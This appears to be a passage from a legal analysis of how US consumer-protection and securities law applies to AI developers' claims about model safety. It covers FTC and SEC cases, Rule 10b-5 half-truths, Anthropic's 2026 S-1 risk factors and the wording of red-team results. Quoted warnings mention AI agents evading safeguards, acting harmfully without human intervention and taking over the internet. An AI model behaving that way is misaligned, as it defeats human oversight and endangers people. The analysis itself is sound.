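In July 2026 the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. In a comment on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) welcomed its confirmation that AI products are not exempt from section 5. He cited the cases against Workado and Evolv, as well as those against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and IntelliVision, which had advertised face recognition free of racial and gender bias. The agency has also kept bringing ordinary deception cases. In August it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over false claims about an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026).

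The FTC's proposed policy statement treats errors caused by the limits of the technology more leniently than deliberate steering (Inside Privacy, *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*, 2026). That leniency would not excuse a company that advertised a model as error-free. The FTC also wants disclosures prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a company could not hide them in its terms of service. Safeguards also change answers, so a developer that sends some requests to a weaker model for safety reasons would be wise to tell customers clearly, even though the FTC's main concern is ideological steering.

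### What counts as misleading an investor

Securities law covers statements and omissions that are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 2% chance of a safety incident that would halve its value. The expected loss is $1 billion, so investors would probably want to know about the risk even though the incident is unlikely.

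Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, doesn't require a company to reveal every material fact, but it bans half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing is a pure omission, while telling the parents "I had dessert" is a half-truth. A developer that tells investors about its 520 clean answers, but not about later tests the model failed, has told a half-truth.

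A warning can mislead in the same way. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that misuse of users' data could harm its business. The investors alleged that Facebook knew the misuse had already happened. A developer that warns its agents "could" evade their safeguards should therefore say if they already have.

Calling a statement an opinion offers limited protection. Under *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that sincerely says "We believe our safeguards are adequate" could still mislead investors if nobody had tested the safeguards, because an investor would assume that someone had.

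### State of mind and forecasts

How much a claimant must prove about the company's state of mind depends on the law they use.

| Who brings the case | What it is about | State of mind they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Deceptive advertising | None |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), against an investment adviser | Misleading clients | Carelessness is enough for some charges |
| Investor, under Rule 10b-5 | Misleading statements about a security | Intent to deceive, or recklessness |
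| Buyer of newly issued shares, under section 11 of the Securities Act | The registration statement, the document a company files to sell the shares | None, if the buyer sues the company itself |

An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must state facts in the complaint that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation. Courts normally put discovery on hold until they decide whether the complaint meets this test, so investors must write it without the developer's test logs, which makes system cards, leaks and former employees important sources. An internal message warning executives that one answer in 174 might be harmful would be strong evidence of fraud if the executives then told investors that the model never gives harmful answers.

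Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in 1995. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labelled the statement as one and gave specific, meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour could cover "we expect our next model to resist more attacks" but not "our current model resists these attacks". It doesn't cover SEC cases or initial public offerings, although courts may still find that clear warnings made a forecast harmless.

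### Two advisers that exaggerated their AI

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia told clients that it used their spending and social media data to help its AI choose investments, which it had never done. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not substantiate the claim.

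Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither company admitted or denied the findings. The SEC relied partly on a marketing rule that requires advisers to reasonably believe they can back up a material factual claim if the agency asks. The FTC's approach is similar. Both cases concerned whether the AI did what the company said, which is much easier to establish than whether a model is safe.

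### What Anthropic told investors

The warnings in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, were unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

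Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It tied these dangers to regulation, its reputation and its business because securities law concerns the risk to the investment.

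These warnings describe dangers but include no estimates of how likely they are. Buyers in the offering could sue over a material omission without proving intent, while an extra warning does a company little harm, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe likely. Its risk reports are more useful for judging that because they give a rating and the reasons for it.

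*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic played down the danger of AI in its filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business risks. The filing's warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies, but Anthropic's chief executive had given a much stronger one a month earlier, when he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. A court might not find the filing's milder wording misleading, since investors could easily have read his statement.

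Anthropic's later statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress included both a forecast about future models and a claim that the company believed that forecast. The forecast might prove wrong without anyone having misled investors, but whether Anthropic believed it was already a matter of fact when it made the statement.

### Advertising the 520 clean answers

The developer whose model gave 520 harmless answers could tell customers: "We tested this version, with its safeguards on, using 520 requests for chemical weapons instructions. None of the answers was harmful. Differently worded requests may get different results." This claim should be lawful if the developer ran the test before publishing it, kept the transcripts, had experts check the grading and left out no contrary results. The warning about differently worded requests should appear beside the claim, since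 few customers will look for it in a system card.

"Blocks 100% of chemical weapons requests" would be much riskier. The developer scored 100% on its test, but customers would take the claim to cover every request. "Tests prove that it cannot help make chemical weapons" would be worse, because no number of test prompts could prove it. The developer could say that fewer than 1% of such requests get a harmful answer, but only if it already had evidence for the assumptions behind that figure, such as the assumption that its test prompts resemble real requests.

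Even the careful version can become misleading. If the developer changes the model or relaxes a filter, it should repeat the test or state that the result applies to an earlier version. If someone finds a reworded prompt that works, the developer should withdraw the claim or report the failure alongside it, partly because SB 53 separately bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For more protection, a large customer can ask the developer to warrant the claim in their contract. The developer would then be liable for breach if the claim was false, however carefully it had tested the model.
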